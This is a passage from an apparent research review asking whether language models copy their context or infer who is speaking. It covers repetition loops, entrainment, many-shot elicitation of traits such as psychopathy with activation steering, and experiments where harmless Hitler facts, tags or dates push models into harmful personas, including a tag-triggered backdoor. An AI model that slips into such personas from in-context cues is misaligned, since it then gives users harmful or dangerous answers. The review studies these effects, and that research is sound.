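Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, also found the other kind of inference. They trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of chains and varied the number of chains. With many chains, the network developed an induction head and estimated the current chain's statistics from the sequence. With few, it inferred which training chain had produced the sequence and predicted from what it had stored about that chain. At intermediate numbers, it used the first method initially and gradually shifted to the second.

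Each strategy matches a Bayesian predictor, but one predictor is given the exact list of chains beforehand and the other is given only the way chains are generated. Identifying a known chain takes less text. It also lets the network predict what follows a token the first time that token appears, because the stored chain contains this information, which the induction head lacks. This is a simple case of predicting held-out behaviour.

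The circuits differed too. The network that identified the chain combined information from across the sequence into an internal summary of the chain, which later layers used to choose the next token. But the type of circuit does not always reveal the computation, since Gibson and colleagues showed that a circuit of this design can, under some conditions, also perform the same computation as an induction head. Speakers are far more complicated than chains with ten states, and it is not known whether language models store them as anything like a set of known sources. The small networks do show that a transformer can learn either method from the same kind of training.

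In a large model, attention heads could serve speaker inference as well as copying. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, stress that heads carry features (directions in the activations that represent properties) as well as token identities. After "Michael Jordan plays", one head can bring the feature for playing basketball forward from "Jordan", although the word "basketball" has not occurred. They count 64,000 such links into the 101st token in the 2024 model Llama 3 70B, each carrying 128 numbers. That is ample capacity for a head to bring forward "this speaker is a cynic" from an earlier reply, but it doesn't prove that any head does so.

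A Bayesian predictor can also give some probability to the hypothesis that the text repeats itself, as much human writing does, from song choruses to contracts. In a series of random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the next token will nearly always match the earlier sequence if the series is repeating, but only once in 50,000 times if it isn't. One match therefore multiplies the odds of repetition by almost 50,000, and two matches by about 2.5 billion. Even a predictor that initially gave repetition a very low probability should start copying almost at once, as an induction head does.

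The repetition hypothesis can also weaken the evidence about the speaker. Once a conversation looks formulaic, a third "Sure" is likely from any speaker, so its likelihood ratio falls towards 1. This may partly explain why evidence accumulates more slowly in real models than in the worked example. A model that repeats a catchphrase may also be copying because it has inferred that phrases recur in this kind of text, so repeated wording alone isn't evidence against inference in general.

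Experiments can test the narrower claim that the model adds something about the speaker that it learned in training and that the context doesn't contain.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

Held-out behaviour remains the most direct test of this claim. The other tests need more care, because each explanation is consistent with some results that seem to favour another.

One such test is to attribute the words to someone else. If the user pastes in the three curt replies as quotations from a comedian, they are almost no evidence about the Assistant, so a model that infers the speaker should lose most of the cynicism. But this change also removes the marker that opened each assistant turn, which induction heads may use as a cue. A fair test has to keep the tokens just before each reply the same, or measure how much of the drop in cynicism comes from losing that cue. The coin-toss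 result suggests that even a model that infers speakers may still show some of the persona.

If the model infers who is speaking, contrary evidence should weaken the whole persona at once. Suppose that after five curt replies the assistant gives a patient, generous answer that the default assistant is nine times more likely to give than the cynic. This divides the odds of the cynic by nine, which offsets two of the curt replies. The posterior for the cynic falls from 0.71 to 0.21, and the predicted rate of the sour remark falls from 0.58 to 0.21. Under copying, the generous answer only adds new material that competes with the old. It might make a generous phrase more likely, but there is no reason to expect the cynic's unrelated habits to disappear.

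The results of disabling heads are harder to interpret. If a persona's held-out behaviour survives the loss of the token-copying heads, literal copying can't be sustaining it. If the behaviour disappears, the result is ambiguous. In the networks that Gibson and colleagues studied, the induction circuit and the identifying circuit both began by attending to the previous token, so damaging that step would have impaired both. Likewise, the heads that find earlier phrases might supply the evidence a model uses to infer the speaker.

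| Test | Literal copying | Concept copying | Speaker inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared wording:** reword the earlier replies so that no phrases recur | The persona largely disappears | The persona persists if the meaning survives | The persona persists if the new wording points as strongly to the same speaker |
| **Held-out behaviour:** test something absent from the context | The rate stays at its starting level | The rate rises only if the behaviour shares a meaning with the replies | The rate rises towards that speaker's own rate, even without shared meaning |
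| **Change of attributed speaker:** keep the words but assign them to someone else | Little change if the cues before each reply stay the same | Little change if the ideas and cues stay the same | A large drop, perhaps with some leakage |
| **Contrary evidence:** add a reply that the persona would be unlikely to give | New wording competes with the old | New ideas compete with the old | All the persona's traits weaken together, and more so the more telling the reply |
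| **Removal of copying heads** | Repeated wording fades when the token-copying heads go | Repeated ideas outlast the token-copying heads but fade when the concept-copying heads go | Held-out behaviour survives, unless the inference depends on the same heads |

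## Experiments that vary how often something appears

A simple way to study persistence is to put a sentence, word or trait into the context a known number of times and measure how probable it becomes afterwards. Copying and speaker inference both predict that the probability rises with each appearance, so the rise alone can't distinguish them. Finding out what the rise depends on is more informative, and researchers have varied the material, the size of the model and its training text.

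### Repeated sentences and repeated pairs

Some of these experiments began as attempts to stop models repeating themselves. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then generated text with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. Given a passage about a crater on the Moon, the model soon wrote that the South Crater is on the southern edge of the northern highlands, then repeated that sentence over and over.

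To measure the tendency, they placed up to 100 copies of a sentence in a row and recorded the average probability the model gave to the tokens in each copy. They did this with 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random words. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 per cent of the tokens. Further copies almost always raised the average, until it levelled off. They named this the self-reinforcement effect. They found it odd because people rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. In the Wikipedia text, the rate of such repeats was about 0.02 per cent.

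Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, found the same effect in larger models. When they repeated the sentence "Answer is A", the probability that LLaMA-7B would write "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. To find the smallest pattern that would reinforce itself, they repeated a string of random tokens, keeping two tokens fixed and replacing the others with new random tokens in each repetition. When the two fixed tokens were next to each other, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to about 0.4 within a few repetitions. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, and the number of tokens between them hardly mattered.

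An induction head would copy the adjacent pair, because it predicts whatever followed the current token earlier in the text. This doesn't help with the separated pair, where the token just before the target is different every time. Copying in these models must therefore involve more than the classic induction circuit. Both effects were also stronger in larger models, especially for separated pairs.

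Yan and colleagues also tested such links in ordinary use. They gave LLaMA-65B multiple-choice exam questions, preceded by worked examples, and measured how much probability it put on the four permitted answers, A to D. Blanking out the text of the example questions and options made no difference, but replacing the option letters or the word "Answer:" with equivalents greatly reduced that probability. So the model kept to the format because of a few fixed markers, and the content contributed almost nothing. The layout of a persona's replies could persist in the same way, because of whatever recurs around them.

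### One appearance is enough

A single appearance in the context can make a word more probable in the model's output. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put a short piece of text in front of a factual question and compared the model's predictions with and without it. The text could be a related fact ("On the inside, bananas are white", before a question about the colour of mangoes), an unrelated fact, or one word picked at random, such as "Promotion". In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, words from the added text became more probable as answers, even when the text was a random word. Such words normally had a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, which the added text could multiply by 10 to 100. The researchers call this effect contextual entrainment, and they traced it to a small set of attention heads that they could switch off.

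The usual rule for induction heads doesn't cover the random word, because "Promotion" stood alone at the start of the prompt and nothing before it appeared again later as a cue. This changes one prediction about the invented conversation on savings and credit cards. If a developer forced the next reply to open with "I'm so sorry to hear that", an induction head would have no earlier copy of those words to match, but "Banks" and "adverts" should still be somewhat more probable than before the conversation began. Words not in the transcript, such as "March", still become no more probable.

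Because even random words became more likely, Niu and colleagues call entrainment mechanistic and argue that no linguistic factor could plausibly explain it. A measurement by Yan and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, divided into stretches of 1,024, they found that the more often a word had already occurred in a stretch, the more likely it was to be the next token. A rare word is usually rare because most texts aren't about its subject, but a text that has used it once probably is. A model trained on such text should therefore raise the probability of "Promotion" after seeing it, however out of place it looks. The heads may be copying, but that copying could still reflect a sensible expectation about how people write.

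False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. "Japan is in Africa" raised "Africa" as an answer to where Greece is by more than "Japan is in Asia" raised "Asia". Speaker inference could explain this, since someone who puts Japan in Africa may well misplace Greece too. But that person could just as easily put Greece in South America, so if this explanation is right, the other wrong continents should also become more likely answers. If only "Africa" does, the model more likely copied the word and gave it extra weight because it was surprising.

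### Larger models copy less of some things

If personas persisted because of this kind of copying, we might expect persistence to follow the strength of entrainment as models grow. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured entrainment for whole sentences across 26 models from seven families. Their score is the average log-probability per token of a reply sentence when it also appears in the context, minus that average when it doesn't. For statements of opinion based on the World Values Survey, a global survey of attitudes, the score in the Qwen3 family fell from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion. On a natural-log scale, having the sentence in the context made the typical token about 50 times more probable in the smallest model and about 28 times more probable in the largest, so the effect declined but remained very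 large.

In the same study, true statements of fact followed this decline, but false ones gained slightly more in larger models. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) measured single words in two older families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, and found that the gain shrank with size when the context was related to the question, whether true or false. In Pythia, the raw score of a word from a related true statement rose by 4.78 in the 410-million-parameter model and by 3.69 in the 12-billion-parameter one. The gain grew with size when the context was an unrelated fact or a random word. Yan and colleagues likewise saw stronger reinforcement of random pairs in larger models. The two newer studies disagree about false statements, perhaps because one scores sentences and the other single words, or because they used different models.

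Liu and Chu also scored sentences that were not in the context, and for these the gain from the context clearly increased with model size. In one test the context gave an opinion about having immigrants as neighbours, the question was about the importance of family, and the candidate reply was an opinion about family. In Qwen3 the context raised this reply's score by 0.06 in the smallest model and 0.27 in the largest. For replies that neither appeared in the context nor answered the question, the gain was roughly 0.4 to 0.6 in the smallest models and roughly 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest.

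The statements share some wording common in opinions, such as "I would" and "because", so literal copying could explain part of this gain. If copying explained most of it, the gain should have shrunk along with sentence entrainment, but it grew. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models pick up the topic or style of the context and favour replies that resemble it. Such a preference goes beyond literal copying, though a model could favour a style without attributing it to anyone.

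The same study let six models answer the survey questions freely. Where a model's usual answer was supportive, it stayed supportive 82 per cent of the time after a supportive statement on another subject and 73 per cent after an opposing one. Where its usual answer was opposed, it stayed opposed 55 per cent of the time after a supportive statement and 64 per cent after an opposing one. So a stance on one subject shifted the answer on another by about nine points. The people who would support one survey item aren't generally the ones who would support the next, so this shift looks more like a tendency to agree or disagree than a persona with particular values.

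### How a loop becomes evidence of more looping

Repetition, an old problem in language models, has returned in models trained to reason at length before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave such models problems from a school mathematics competition and counted an answer as looping if some run of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it was trained on, looped in 4 per cent. In two looping answers they examined closely, the probability of the top next token climbed towards 1 once the loop had started, so the model became increasingly likely to continue the loop.

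To find out where the growing certainty comes from, Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers on walks through a simple map. Each walk goes from a start point to a junction with five paths, only one of which leads to the goal. At both points, the walk returns to the start with probability 0.3 and otherwise moves on. The transformers could not learn to recognise the right path, so they spread the remaining 0.7 over all five, about 0.14 each. This made returning to the start the most probable single move at the junction, so with greedy decoding the transformers kept going back.

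In networks trained only on these walks, the probability of going back stayed at about 0.3 however long the loop had lasted. The researchers then replaced one training example in a thousand with a walk that only moved back and forth between the start and the junction. In networks trained on this mixture, the probability of going back rose towards 1 as the loop continued.

A predictor that infers which kind of walk produced the sequence would behave this way. An ordinary walk moves from the start to the junction with probability 0.7 and goes back with probability 0.3, so it completes a round trip with probability 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. A shuttling walk always completes it, so each round trip multiplies the odds of a shuttling walk by 1/0.21, or nearly 5. If p is the posterior probability of a shuttling walk, the predicted probability of going back is p + 0.3(1 − p). The table gives both probabilities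 for an ideal predictor that starts from odds of 1 to 999, when the walk has just returned to the junction.

| Round trips completed | Probability that this is a shuttling walk | Predicted probability of going back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A rare kind of text can thus take over the prediction after a handful of repetitions. The networks trained with and without the shuttling walks had the same architecture and went round the same loop, but only one group grew more certain. The difference came from what they had learned in training about walks that repeat, although the output alone would suggest that the network was copying itself.

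It also helps explain why sentences reinforce themselves, since one exact repeat is strong evidence that a text repeats itself, however rare such texts are. On this account, a repeated string of random words should be the strongest evidence of all, yet in Xu and colleagues' model random strings reinforced themselves less than ordinary sentences did. In the much larger models that Yan and colleagues tested, random strings also rose to a probability near 1, so the weaker effect may have been a limitation of the smaller model.

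The small networks were not ideal predictors either. In a variant where all five paths were equally likely, Pipis and colleagues had to make 1 per cent of the training walks repetitive before certainty built up. The probability of the favourite path then rose from 0.21 on the first visit to the junction to 0.80 on the tenth. An ideal predictor could have managed with a tenth as many repetitive walks at the cost of one or two more rounds. (These figures come from a corrected version of the work. Taehyun Kim had pointed out to the researchers a fault in how they trained the networks, and their main conclusions survived the retraining.)

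The loops on the map began because the choice at the junction was hard, not because of any shuttling walk. Once they had begun, the network's own output became misleading evidence of one. A persona that starts with an unlucky sample could become established in the same way. Something similar may have happened with the two reasoning models. When QwQ-32B continued one of OpenThinker's looping answers from an early point, it found the mistake and solved the problem. When it continued from a later point, after OpenThinker had repeated the loop several times, all five of its greedy continuations fell into the same loop. Pipis and colleagues suggest that a confused history may lead even the better model to continue in a confused way. This is a single case, and the later point may simply have been harder to continue from.

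Inferring that a text repeats is still very different from inferring who wrote it. A shuttling walk follows one pattern, which the context shows in full, so identifying the walk and copying its last moves lead to the same prediction. To tell the two apart, researchers need material where the right answer changes from one example to the next.

### Traits and up to 128 examples

Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 questions, one set each for psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asks the model whether it would say a given statement, Yes or No. The answer that matches the trait is Yes for half the questions in each set and No for the other half.

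The context was a chat in which the assistant had already answered some of these questions, always in the way that matched the trait. The researchers tested 25 numbers of examples, from 0 to 128. For each number, they drew 100 random sequences of examples, added a new question to the end of each, and recorded the probability of the trait-matching answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, their main model, this probability changed slowly at first, then rose steeply and levelled off near 1.

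They describe the rise with an equation for the log-odds of the trait against its absence:

log-odds = b + γN^(1 − α) + a·m

N is the number of examples. The constant b is the log-odds before any examples, which is strongly negative for a trait that the model rarely shows. The constant γ sets how much the examples count, and α, between 0 and 1, makes each further example count for less. The last term is the effect of activation steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to a model's internal activations. The strength of the steering is m, and a is its effect per unit of strength.

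The evidence term starts from Bayes' rule, under which N matching answers would add up to γN if each were an equally strong and independent piece of evidence. Earlier studies had found that predictions improve more slowly than this, following a power law in the length of the context, so Bigelow and colleagues multiplied γN by N^(−α). The correction makes sense if questions about one trait overlap, because the fortieth answer then adds little evidence to the first 39. But the correction comes from measurements, and Bayes' rule applied to two fixed candidates with independent answers doesn't predict it.

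To turn the log-odds into a rate of trait-matching answers, the researchers set the rate equal to the posterior probability of the trait. This assumes that a psychopath always gives the matching answer and the default assistant never does. That is cruder than using rates of 0.8 and 0.05, as in the earlier example about the cynic, but it leaves only four numbers to fit.

Suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, so the evidence term is the square root of N. These values are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

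| Examples | Log-odds | Rate of trait-matching answers | Rate with steering that adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 9 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 36 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The trait becomes more likely than not at the point where the log-odds cross zero. Setting the equation to zero and solving for N gives

N\* = [−(b + a·m) / γ]^(1 / (1 − α))

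which is 16 examples without steering in this case, 9 with steering that adds 1, and 25 with steering that subtracts 1. Since the square root flattens as N grows, a small change in the starting point can save or cost many examples. The researchers point out the risk for safety, because a slightly longer context or slightly stronger steering could then produce a sudden change in behaviour.

The researchers built the steering direction by averaging a model's activations over questions with the trait-matching answer and subtracting the average over questions with the other answer. They then multiplied this difference by m and added it at one layer. In the equation, this acts on the prior, as if the model had started out more inclined to the trait, and adds the same amount to the log-odds however many examples there are. The experiments matched the equation over a limited range of m, where positive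 steering shifted the whole curve towards fewer examples and negative steering shifted it towards more. Beyond that range the relation broke down, and with very strong steering the answers drifted to chance even after many examples.

For each trait and model, the researchers fitted the four constants to 725 averages, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of examples. To check the fit, they left out three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the rates at those strengths from the remaining data. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and actual rates averaged 0.98 across the five traits, and the correlation for the crossing point N\* was 0.97. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the correlations for the rates were 0.97 or 0.98. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models readily show anyway, such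 as an interest in science.

### What the curves can and cannot prove

Because the earlier answers were split about evenly between Yes and No, the experiments rule out one simple kind of copying. A head that found the marker before each earlier answer and copied whatever came next would raise the probability of Yes and No about equally, so the rate of matching answers would stay near a half. In the experiments the rate approached 1, so the models must have used the content of the questions.

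Induction heads could have found a similar earlier question and copied its answer. If the new statement were "I would lie to get a promotion", and an earlier one, "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want", had the answer Yes, a head that matched the two by meaning would copy the Yes. If the new statement were "I feel bad when I hurt people", the nearest earlier one might be "I care about how others feel", with the answer No, and the head would copy the No. Some heads do match loosely and copy a label, such as one that Olsson and colleagues found sorting lines like "June grape: 1".

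Copying of this sort produces nearly the same curve. Suppose that any given example has a 5 per cent chance of being close enough to the new question, that the model copies the answer if at least one is, and that it otherwise gives the matching answer 2 per cent of the time. With N examples the rate is

0.02 + 0.98 × (1 − 0.95^N)

which comes to 0.02 with no examples, 0.20 with 4, 0.38 with 9, 0.57 with 16, 0.85 with 36 and 0.96 with 64. Plotted against the square root of N, these rates also form an S. Their correlation with the unsteered rates in the table above is 0.99, although this model has no belief about the trait at all. A correlation of 0.98 is therefore no evidence that a language model is weighing up who is speaking.

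The test was also easier than the figure makes it look. The researchers held out steering strengths but kept every number of examples in the fit, so most predictions filled a gap between neighbouring curves. It would have been harder to predict the effect of 128 examples from that of the first 16, or to predict answers to a new kind of question. The researchers also fitted averages over 100 sequences, and they note that the equation fits the averages better than the raw answers. An average can rise smoothly even when each sequence either contains a useful example or doesn't.

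One of the researchers' extensions makes it harder to read the equation as an account of personas. They gave models financial news sentences with rotated labels, so that "Positive", "Neutral" and "Negative" each stood for one of the others. The models needed many more examples to learn the new labels, but the equation fitted again, with a correlation of 0.96. No familiar kind of person labels news this way, so the equation seems to describe how models learn many sorts of pattern from examples, whether or not the pattern is evidence about a speaker.

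When there are two possible answers, the log-odds between them are the difference between their raw scores. Steering and examples will therefore add together in the log-odds if they don't interfere with each other, and this is true of copying as much as of belief. The result does show that the two interfere little within the tested range. Bigelow and colleagues also rebuilt the steering direction from prompts that already contained examples. The direction changed abruptly as soon as there was an extra example, and at equal length it had less effect than the original, which they found counterintuitive and could not yet explain.

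The steering is better evidence that the models represent the traits. It raised the matching answers overall, whereas a direction that merely favoured "Yes" would have improved half of the answers and worsened the other half. The direction must therefore have affected something that connects the content of a statement with the answer that suits the trait. There is a further hint in Llama-3.1-8B, where narcissism took the most examples to bring out and also responded least to small amounts of steering. Both would follow if the model represented narcissism less distinctly than the other traits, whereas copying from similar questions would not explain the weak steering. But this is one trait out of five, and a model could represent a trait without representing a speaker who has it.

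The number of examples a model needs may distinguish copying from inference better than the shape of the curve does. Llama-3.1-70B began to give trait-matching answers after only a few examples. When three or four examples are drawn at random from 1,000, often none of them will closely resemble a new question, so copying from a near match should fail in many cases. Copying could succeed in those cases only if almost any two questions about psychopathy counted as similar, and a model that matched so loosely would already be using something close to the trait.

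## Experiments that test for behaviour never shown in the context

Bigelow and colleagues' test questions always concerned the same trait as their examples, so a model could sometimes have copied the answer to a similar question. In a stricter test, the context contains evidence about a speaker, and the test question shares neither wording nor subject with that evidence.

The experiment also needs a control, because a long, unusual context might change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the speaker. War stories, for example, could make a model more warlike no matter who tells them. The best control keeps the words almost the same and changes only what they imply about the speaker.

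### Harmless facts about a dictator

In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on archaic bird names, and it then responded like a nineteenth-century speaker. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether examples in the context could have a similar effect without changing the weights.

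The researchers wrote questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, including his favourite music and daily habits. For example, the answer to "Where were you born?" was "I was born in Austria near the German border." None of these facts was harmful, and none identified him by itself. The researchers put different numbers of them before a test question. Five identity questions asked for the speaker's full name, town of birth, year of birth, mother's name and father's name. Five other questions were unrelated to the facts, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world and what it really thought about women and men.

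They asked each question 20 times in separate conversations, which gave 100 answers per measure for each number of facts. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and scored the other answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

Llama 3.3 70B answered as Hitler about half the time after six facts and almost always after 15. Its alignment score on the unrelated questions fell over the same range. The size of the fall is uncertain. Berczi and colleagues report a drop from about 92 to about 53 in one place, but a score of only 20 to 30 after 32 facts in another. On a broader set of 38 questions, the average fell less, from about 91 to about 74. Many of those questions concerned AI and society, where the persona made little difference.

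Speaker inference can explain why such weak clues add up so quickly. Suppose the odds of Hitler against the default assistant start at one to a million, and each fact is ten times likelier from him. Six facts multiply the odds by 10⁶ and make the two equally probable. (These numbers are invented, and each fact would also raise the odds of other Austrians of his generation until the combination ruled them out.)

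Literal copying can't explain the result, because the facts didn't include his name or any opinions about women or government. One identity question, about his town of birth, does overlap with the context because an example gives the region, but the model still has to supply the town from what it learned in training.

GPT-4.1 took on the identity in at most about 90 per cent of answers, and its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. Among the open models, Qwen3-Next 80B needed more facts than Llama, and GPT-OSS 120B was the hardest to shift. GPT-4.1 was easier to shift than Llama, however, when Berczi and colleagues used material about the Terminator, the film robot that comes to kill in 1984 and to protect in 1995. When the prompt placed the conversation in 1984, GPT-4.1 gave evil answers 44 per cent of the time after a single example and 70 to 79 per cent of the time after more.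 Llama reached only about 30 per cent after 32 examples. When the date was 1995, both models gave evil answers 2 to 8 per cent of the time.

The Terminator result comes close to the control described above. A date has no inherent connection to killing or protecting, so the model needs to know the films to link them.

### Fame, and the failure with bird names

If a model draws on what it learned about a speaker in training, it should do better with speakers it learned more about. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this incidentally in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, when they repeated the experiment in Llama 3.3 70B with 15 personas. Ten were historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Their identity questions covered the speaker's name, era and occupation. They also asked open questions,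 such as a request for three thoughts on the nature of truth, and had a judge score the answers from 0 for a generic assistant to 100 for deeply in character.

| Facts in the context | Answers that embody the persona (%) | Worldview score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 10.4 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 25.1 | 13.1 |
| 20 | 46.9 | 28.4 |
| 32 | 50.4 | 30.4 |

Six facts were enough for Hitler but had little effect on the average persona here. Results also differed widely around the average. After 32 facts, the famous characters reached 80 to 100 per cent on identity, while the obscure ones stayed at zero. Copying doesn't explain this difference, because the obscure characters' contexts contained as many facts in the same format. Part of the difference may come from the test itself, since a model can't name somebody it has never read about, and a general type has no name.

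Berczi and colleagues also tried three more sets of examples from the training research, about German cities, Israeli dishes and old bird names. Up to 90 examples produced essentially no change of persona. The bird names are potentially the clearest evidence that a model represents a speaker, but so far they have changed the persona only when used in training.

The researchers suggest that the context has to point to a coherent persona that appears widely in the training data. This can't fully explain the bird result, because training on old bird names does bring out a nineteenth-century persona. Another possibility is that the examples in the context may come from a quiz on old bird names, which would produce such answers as reliably as a Victorian speaker would and is far more likely in a chat with an assistant. The likelihood ratio between the two is then about 1, so 90 examples would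 raise the probability of a Victorian speaker no more than one would. This would explain why the persona doesn't appear in context, but not why it appears after training, since a quiz would explain the training examples just as well.

### The same facts with and without a tag

Facts about Hitler might make a model's answers worse without any inference about a speaker, by activating everything the model associates with him, including cruelty and dictatorship. These associations could then affect an answer about ruling the world. An experiment by Berczi and colleagues limits how much this could explain.

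The researchers filled the context with equal numbers of two kinds of example. In the first, the assistant gave a fact about Hitler's life as its own, and a pair of tags marked the start and end of the example. In the second, which had no tags, it gave a normal reply, such as that it was an AI and had no birthplace. When they then asked the identity questions, Llama answered as Hitler almost every time if the tags were present, but stayed closer to the ordinary assistant if they were absent. The pattern reversed when the researchers moved the tags to the normal replies.

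The context held the same facts whether or not the final question had tags, so the presence of those facts can't explain the difference. The model had connected each identity with a format, but attention heads could have done this by matching formats. A head that finds earlier examples with the same tags would gather information mainly from the Hitler facts when the question is tagged, and mainly from the normal replies when it isn't. The model would still have to infer who the facts described, since his name isn't there to copy. The main result concerns identity, so it's weaker evidence that a tag controls the persona's values.

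The researchers also tried contrary evidence on versions of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on 90 of the Hitler facts. They filled the context with normal replies, for example that an AI has no physical form and so doesn't wear glasses. These replies recovered 68 per cent of the lost alignment on the unrelated questions in a lightly trained version, but 14 per cent in a version trained for longer. Remarks about glasses improved answers about politics, as speaker inference predicts. But copying could also explain the improvement, because the replies gave the model phrases such as "As an AI" to copy, and a reply that opens that way will probably continue safely.

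One version of the model was trained to become Hitler only when it saw the tags. Putting tagged normal replies in its context cut the share of answers in which it identified as Hitler from 60 per cent to zero, while untagged ones raised it to 72 per cent. Berczi and colleagues conclude that the model keeps separate estimates of the speaker for tagged and untagged text, and that untagged replies strengthen the contrast between them. The fall to zero is strong evidence that the tags matter. The rise is much less certain, since a 12-point difference could easily be chance if each figure rests on 100 answers, as in the main experiment.

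### Yes and No to nonsense

It's hard to be sure that nothing in a famous person's biography bears on the test questions. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (Feng and Radmard, 2025) instead used questions that mean almost nothing, such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?", each answered Yes or No.

In the first of two stages, they prompted a model to play either an aligned persona or one that gave dangerous advice on a single subject, such as medicine, finance or sport. After the model had answered some questions on that subject, they asked it the nonsense questions and recorded the log-odds of Yes against No. On many questions, one persona favoured Yes and the other No, and they kept the questions where the log-odds differed most.

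In the second stage, they started a new conversation without the persona prompt or the advice. It contained only the chosen nonsense questions, each with the answer that one of the personas had been relatively more likely to give. Both personas had the same questions in the same order, so only the answers differed. As a further control, the researchers paired the same questions with random answers.

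They didn't wait to see whether the model would now give dangerous advice. Instead they took answers that the two personas had already written and measured how probable the model found them. For a context c, let

D(c) = average log P(aligned answers | c) − average log P(misaligned answers | c)

where the averages are per token and over many answers. The effect of a persona's Yes and No answers is then

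D(persona's answers) − D(random answers)

and a negative value means that the context has made the misaligned advice relatively more probable. Suppose that after random answers the aligned advice averages −1.0 and the misaligned advice −1.4, so that D is 0.4. After the misaligned persona's answers, the averages are −1.1 and −1.3, so D is 0.2 and the effect is −0.2. The model has shifted towards the dangerous advice but still finds the safe advice more probable. (The numbers are again invented.) This measure can therefore detect an influence too weak to change what users would see.

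In Mistral Small 24B, the effect was in the predicted direction for every subject. It also spread between subjects, so Yes and No answers from a persona that gave bad medical advice affected financial advice too. Advice about sport shifted most, whichever subject the answers came from. Radmard (2025) points out in a summary of the work that the answers seem to carry more information about the persona than about its subject.

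In Llama 3.1 8B, financial advice barely changed with any of the contexts, including the one built from the financial persona's own answers. Only the answers that followed medical advice reliably affected every subject.

A further test on Mistral produced the opposite of what a simple account of speaker inference predicts. The researchers left the dangerous advice in the first conversation but removed the persona prompt before asking the nonsense questions. Dangerous advice is evidence of a dangerous adviser, so the Yes and No answers should still have carried that persona forward. Instead, the answers made aligned advice more probable in the new conversation. Radmard suggests that the unexplained advice made the model defensive, and that its answers carried this defensive persona forward. This may be right, but the explanation came after the result, and nobody has tested it separately.

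### Whether the Yes answers were balanced

The experiment was meant to rule out an explanation by entangled tokens, which are tokens whose probabilities tend to rise and fall together. Researchers had proposed this entanglement to explain subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait by training on innocuous-looking text from another model that has the trait. According to *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, keeping the questions identical isolates inference about the persona from this effect, since only the Yes and No answers can differ.

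The control works fully only if Yes is about equally common in all the contexts. Because there are only two possible answers, whenever Yes is more likely from the misaligned persona than from the aligned one, No is more likely from the aligned one. The proportions of Yes and No are therefore reversed between their contexts. If 70 per cent of the answers in the misaligned persona's context are Yes, the figure is 30 per cent in the aligned persona's context and about 50 per cent in the random one.

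Such an imbalance could mean that copying explains the result after all. If someone asks whether it's fine to stop taking antibiotics early, dangerous advice may well start with "Yes" and safe advice with "No". If "Yes" appears often in the context, copying it would make the dangerous answer more probable through its first word alone. Averaging over all the tokens of an answer would reduce this effect but not remove it, and the effect to be explained may also be small.

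Some of the nonsense questions contain a negation, such as whether it is "untrue that jellyfish sway elegantly", so Yes doesn't always mean agreement. The negations don't ensure equal numbers of Yes and No answers, though, and Radmard's summary gives no count. The researchers could test whether an effect comes only from the number of Yes answers by shuffling each persona's answers among the questions. That would keep the number the same but destroy the match between answer and question, so any effect that disappeared would have depended on the match.

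Even with perfect balance, the nonsense answers would be unusual evidence about a speaker, because no type of person is known for particular views on teaspoons and origami. The link between these answers and bad advice presumably comes from how a particular model works, and the same model produced and read the answers. So the experiment could show that a model recovers a hidden state from its own past output without showing that it uses knowledge of people to do so.

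Evidence from inside the models is limited. The researchers found a direction in the activations that separates a model told to be aligned from one told to be deceptively misaligned. In later layers, the Yes and No answers shifted activations along this direction much as they shifted the advice. In earlier layers, the shift was often in the opposite direction, and the researchers have no explanation.

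### Is the model only playing a part?

The main objection to the biographical experiments is that the model recognises a request to play a role. A reader of the study by Berczi and colleagues tried to reproduce it with Llama 3.3 70B and 15 random facts. When asked about gender roles, the model replied that the user seemed to be building a profile of somebody, then guessed what views such a person would hold. The reader thought this looked more like following an unstated instruction than selecting a persona.

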